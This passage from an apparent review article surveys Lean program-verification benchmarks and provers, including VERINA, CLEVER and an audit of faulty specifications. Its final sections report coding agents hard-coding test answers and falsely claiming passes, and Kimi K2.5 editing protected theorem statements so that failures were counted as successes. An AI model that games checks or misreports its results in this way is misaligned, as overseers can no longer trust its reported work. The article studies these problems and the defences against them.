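Hu and colleagues measured how much such lemmas can help, using theorems about entropy from a single file in a mathematics project. GPT-4o proved 9 percent of the theorems when given the file's definitions, 22 percent when it could also read the statements of earlier lemmas, and 34 percent when it could read the proofs of those lemmas too. Full source files might have helped with heapsort too, if they contain lemmas about order. The excerpts that Lohn and Welleck print contain only the two lemmas about size.

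## Later tests of program proofs in Lean

Nobody seems to have published a score on miniCodeProps since 2024. Later papers cite the benchmark but test provers on newer sets of Lean problems, so readers have to infer the current ability of provers from those results. The two most similar sets, VERINA (189 tasks) and CLEVER (161 tasks), appeared in 2025 and consist of short, self-contained programs. The first models tested on them failed almost every time, but by October 2026 one system had settled every task in VERINA.

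### Proofs for finished programs

In one VERINA task, the function `FindSingleNumber` takes a list in which one number occurs once and all the others occur twice, and returns the number that occurs once. For [4, 7, 4] it returns 7. The specification consists of a precondition, which states which inputs are allowed, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of the output. The theorem is that the output meets the postcondition whenever the input meets the precondition.

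Much of the work is proving facts that the theorem doesn't include. The precondition counts occurrences with Lean's library function `count`, while the postcondition takes the length of the output of `filterlist`, the task's own function for collecting all copies of a number. A natural proof first needs a lemma that the two counts are equal, much as the heap proof in miniCodeProps needed a lemma about merging.

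In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to find such lemmas. The model splits the goal into lemmas, splits those further if necessary, and then tries to prove what remains. Lean has to accept a proof that the lemmas imply the goal. Because a false lemma can imply anything, a testing tool also tries each lemma on random inputs. If it finds a counterexample, the system discards the split.

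Among the surviving splits, the system prefers those that leave simpler goals, and it measures simplicity by counting operators. The `FindSingleNumber` theorem has 18. One split gives a lemma about the single number, with 7 operators, and a lemma about all the other numbers, with 8. The score compares the largest lemma with the original goal, so here it is at most 1 − 8/18, or about 0.56. (The formula uses a smoothed maximum, which lowers the score somewhat.)

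In October, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) introduced EasyProver in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*. The system instead uses Anthropic's Fable 5 model without further training. An agent working on a proof can start other agents to work on a lemma or try another approach, and the hardest proofs used more than 300 agents. The table compares both systems with earlier provers on VERINA, CLEVER and AlgoVeri, a set of 77 classical algorithms.

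| Prover | VERINA | CLEVER | AlgoVeri |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best general model, 128 attempts | 19.6% | 23.6% | 18.2% |
| Best prover trained on mathematics, 128 attempts | 24.3% | 25.5% | 23.4% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover, 32 runs | 68.8% | 54.0% | 62.3% |
| EasyProver, proved or refuted | 189/189 | 113/143 | 77/77 |

Li and colleagues' system used far more computation per task than the models it beat. Each of its 32 runs allowed up to 128 rounds of splitting and up to 128 rounds of revision for every lemma. Their experiments that swapped parts of the system are more informative than that comparison. Gemini 3 Flash proved 19.6 percent of VERINA by writing whole proofs, and 54.4 percent when GPT-5.2 Pro split the goals for it. Using the specially trained model for both jobs raised the score to 68.8 percent. In 2024, Lohn and Welleck had suggested better algorithms and specialised training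 as ways forward. Both helped here, but splitting the goals, which also takes extra computation, helped more.

EasyProver's perfect score on VERINA's 189 statements counts refutations as well as proofs. Li and colleagues found counterexamples to 23 of the statements. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, settled 183 in 2025, proving 160 and refuting 23. Ganguly and colleagues don't give this split for their own system. They also didn't test Fable 5 with ordinary Lean tools, so it is unclear how much the team of agents adds to what the model could do alone.

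Since EasyProver had solved nearly all of the existing benchmark problems, Ganguly and colleagues built a harder benchmark, AEGIS. A coding agent writes Rust solutions to LeetCode programming problems, and a tool called Aeneas translates them into Lean. Another agent then writes statements about the translated programs. EasyProver had 30 minutes for each of 2,000 statements and proved 1,054, or 52.7 percent. It proved 84.1 percent of the statements about edge cases but 31.0 percent of the explicit contracts.

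The translated programs add difficulties that are absent from miniCodeProps. In the statement that `ins` makes a list one element longer, lengths are natural numbers, which have no upper limit. A Rust program typically stores a number in 32 or 64 bits, so adding 1 can overflow. The Lean translation represents every such operation as one that may fail, and the prover has to show that it never does. The prover also has to reason about loops that change their variables.

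### Proofs inside larger projects

The tasks described so far need few definitions beyond those in Lean's library. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes 500 theorems from 23 public Lean projects on subjects such as compilers, type systems and cryptographic circuits. Its theorems depend, directly or indirectly, on an average of 38 items from their projects, compared with 3 for a VERINA task.

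Xin and colleagues gave the models either as much of the project as would fit or only the material relevant to the known proof. Gemini 3 Pro did best, proving 34.8 percent of the theorems in the first setting and 41.0 percent in the second, so it failed on most theorems even when it was given the right lemmas. Failure correlated most strongly with the length of the longest chain of definitions that a theorem depended on.

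Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained to prove mathematical theorems, scored only 5.6 percent with the selected material. Xin and colleagues conclude that provers tuned for Mathlib-style mathematics transfer poorly to software projects. By contrast, a much smaller model trained on Mathlib roughly matched GPT-4o on miniCodeProps in 2024.

The two results are compatible because almost everything else differed. The 2024 model worked on small programs and saw the new proof state after every tactic. Goedel-Prover-V2 had 8 attempts at theorems that involved long chains of unfamiliar definitions. Gemini also had 8 attempts, but with up to three rounds of repair for each. Xin and colleagues gave Goedel-Prover-V2 no repair rounds, on the grounds that it has its own feedback loop. They say they can't tell which factor caused the low score. On VeriBench-FTP, a 2025 set of 857 theorems about programs, a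 smaller version of Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 39.56 percent with 32 attempts per theorem.

Specialisation in mathematics can't be the whole explanation, because Aristotle, which is best known for solving olympiad problems, proved 69 of 100 VeriSoftBench theorems. Gemini 3 Pro proved 65 under the same conditions. Both systems were given the earlier lemmas from each theorem's own file. Without those lemmas, Gemini proved 41.

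*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports a similar contrast from preliminary experiments on 183 sound VERINA tasks. Aristotle proved 132 and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, proved 136. Kimina-Prover, a mathematics model that wrote each proof in one go without seeing Lean's response, proved 34. The ability to retry a proof after reading Lean's errors seems to matter more than whether a prover was trained in mathematics.

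### Writing the program as well

miniCodeProps supplies the program and the specification. CLEVER supplies only a description in English, with some fixed definitions. The model first writes a formal specification and proves it equivalent to a reference specification written by a person. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. In the original 2025 tests, no method got through all four steps on more than 1 of the 161 problems. VERINA covers the same ground but relies mostly on tests to judge the specifications, because its automatic prover rarely settles whether they are right.

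In the vericoding benchmark (2025), a model gets a formal specification and has to write a program and a proof that the program meets it. The benchmark has more than 12,000 problems across Lean, Dafny and Verus. Models succeeded on about 27 percent of the Lean problems and 82 percent of the Dafny ones. Part of the gap arises because in Dafny the programmer adds hints to the code and an automatic solver does most of the proving, whereas in Lean the model has to produce the proof itself.

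Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, reran 423 of the Lean problems with newer models. In the original set-up, where a model has a few attempts and sees Lean's errors from the previous attempt, GPT-5.4 with its reasoning mode off solved 24.6 percent of these problems, slightly more than the 22.5 percent GPT-5 had solved in 2025.

Yao then let the model reason before answering, see its earlier attempts and search Mathlib for useful lemmas. GPT-5.4 solved 60.3 percent with 10 calls to the model per problem and 95.0 percent with 50. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini went from zero to 36.6 percent with 10 calls. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the three changes, but it shows that scores from a restrictive set-up can greatly understate a model's ability. The 2024 scores on miniCodeProps also came from restrictive set-ups.

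A model that writes its own program can also choose a slow one with a simple proof, unless the specification mentions speed. miniCodeProps doesn't give models this choice.

### The audit of CLEVER

Sosso and colleagues ran three coding agents, including Claude Code with Opus 4.6, on all 161 CLEVER problems. The agents could edit a Lean file, read the errors and search the libraries. Claude and GPT-5.4 had one hour per attempt, and Kimi K2.5 had four. If an agent couldn't finish a task, it could report that the task was faulty, but it had to give an argument or a counterexample.

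The agents found faults in 80 of the 161 reference specifications. Four problems were impossible because of a fixed part other than the reference specification. In 13 more, the English description allowed a reasonable reading that differed from the reference. CLEVER's authors reviewed and accepted all these findings.

With half of the references faulty, the choice of denominator makes a large difference:

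| Result | Out of | Claude Code | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrote a defensible specification | all 161 | 159 (98.8%) | 150 (93.2%) | 140 (87.0%) |
| Proved it equivalent to the reference | all 161 | 67 (41.6%) | 60 (37.3%) | 46 (28.6%) |
| Proved it equivalent to the reference | 80 with sound references | 65 (81.3%) | 58 (72.5%) | 44 (55.0%) |
| Proved a program correct against the reference | all 161 | 104 (64.6%) | 105 (65.2%) | 77 (47.8%) |
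| Proved a program correct against the reference | 78 sound and feasible | 70 (89.7%) | 72 (92.3%) | 53 (67.9%) |
| Defensible specification of its own, program and proof | 157 feasible | 151 (96.2%) | 142 (90.4%) | 118 (75.2%) |

By CLEVER's own rule for passing the whole test, Claude succeeded on 59 of the 161 problems, compared with the single success in 2025. (Claude had three rounds of writing specifications and the other agents had two.)

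The 96.2 percent in the last row is the most favorable figure, but it depends on the least rigorous judgment. Lean checked the proofs, while the agents themselves decided whether a specification was a defensible reading of the English. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's work and found its verdicts reliable. The figures out of 78 are the best measure of proof writing alone, because people wrote those specifications and the audit found no faults in them.

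### Faulty specifications

Most of the faulty references (48 of 80) contain mistakes in writing Lean. The most common is writing "and" instead of "if ... then". For example, a sensible specification for a function that returns the largest element of a list is "if the list isn't empty, then the result is its largest element". With "and", the specification requires the list not to be empty, so no program can satisfy it when given an empty list.

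Other errors make the specification too weak. One reference required only that exactly one set has no elements, which is true whatever the program does. Subtraction also causes errors, because 3 − 5 is 0 for Lean's natural numbers. Most of the remaining errors come from misreading the task, such as confusing the median with the midpoint between the smallest and largest values.

A proof doesn't reliably reveal these faults. Of the 104 programs that Claude proved correct against the references, 34 were for problems with a faulty reference or, in one case, a faulty helper function. So about a third of its accepted proofs showed that a program meets a faulty specification. The fault is more extreme in one problem from FVAPPS, a 2025 benchmark by Dougherty and Mehta that turns programming exercises into Lean theorems, where a program that always returns 0 meets every stated property.

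CLEVER's equivalence check accepts two specifications if every program that meets either one also meets the other. It therefore accepts any two specifications that no program can meet, even if they are otherwise unrelated. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind.

Even when the specification is right, Lean's guarantee covers only the program as defined in Lean. If the program that runs is in another language, people need a reason to trust the translation. Ganguly and colleagues ran their Rust programs and the Lean versions on the same inputs and compared the results, so part of their evidence again comes from testing.

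The audit supports Lohn and Welleck's view that a human needs to validate statements, but it also shows how unreliable humans are at this. People wrote CLEVER's references carefully, as an answer key, and half were wrong. Agents then found the faults and people confirmed them, which looks more promising than leaving either to work alone. A person still has to settle what an ambiguous request meant. For example, one CLEVER problem asks for dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy, and a proof cannot determine whether 3-5-2024 should be accepted.

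### Proofs for AI-written code

Yao presents verified code as a response to a safety problem. Coding agents sometimes change or avoid the tests they are supposed to pass, hard-code the expected answers, or falsely report that tests passed. Memorising the answers to a few tests doesn't help with a proof. Yao adds that proofs matter more now that AI models are good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Experts have already built verified cryptographic software, operating-system kernels and compilers, but it took a great deal of work. Language models could make it cheaper. In Sosso and colleagues' audit, Claude's median cost for a proof attempt was $1.17.

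Ganguly and colleagues also see a use for proofs in training. A model rewarded for passing tests may learn to exploit them, whereas a proof is a stricter condition that a computer can check with little computation. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs Not Just Tests* argues for using proofs in evaluation, since leading models now pass nearly all the tests in some benchmarks while their proof scores remain in single digits. The later results on VERINA suggest that small proof benchmarks won't distinguish the best systems for long either.

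Agents can cheat on proofs too. In early runs of the audit, Kimi K2.5 often edited parts of the file it wasn't allowed to change. It added an assumption to the theorem it had to prove, or rewrote the specification, and some of these edits caused failures to be reported as successes. Lean accepted the altered theorems because their proofs were valid, so Sosso and colleagues had to add a check that restored the original text. Ganguly and colleagues likewise guard against such edits by having a separate agent write the statement and freezing it before the prover starts.

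Protecting the statement doesn't make it good, and someone still has to supply it. The statements in *FVSpec* come from property-based tests, so programmers at least wanted them to be true of a working program. They can still be too weak, like the length property of `ins`.

On this evidence, the approach suits small components whose purpose is easy to state exactly. Proofs inside large projects were much less reliable in the early 2026 tests, and EasyProver left almost half of the AEGIS statements unproved in October. Many behaviours that worry safety researchers also have no agreed formal statement. Yao mentions agents that take destructive actions or publish sensitive information, and proving that an agent's sorting function works would not rule out either.
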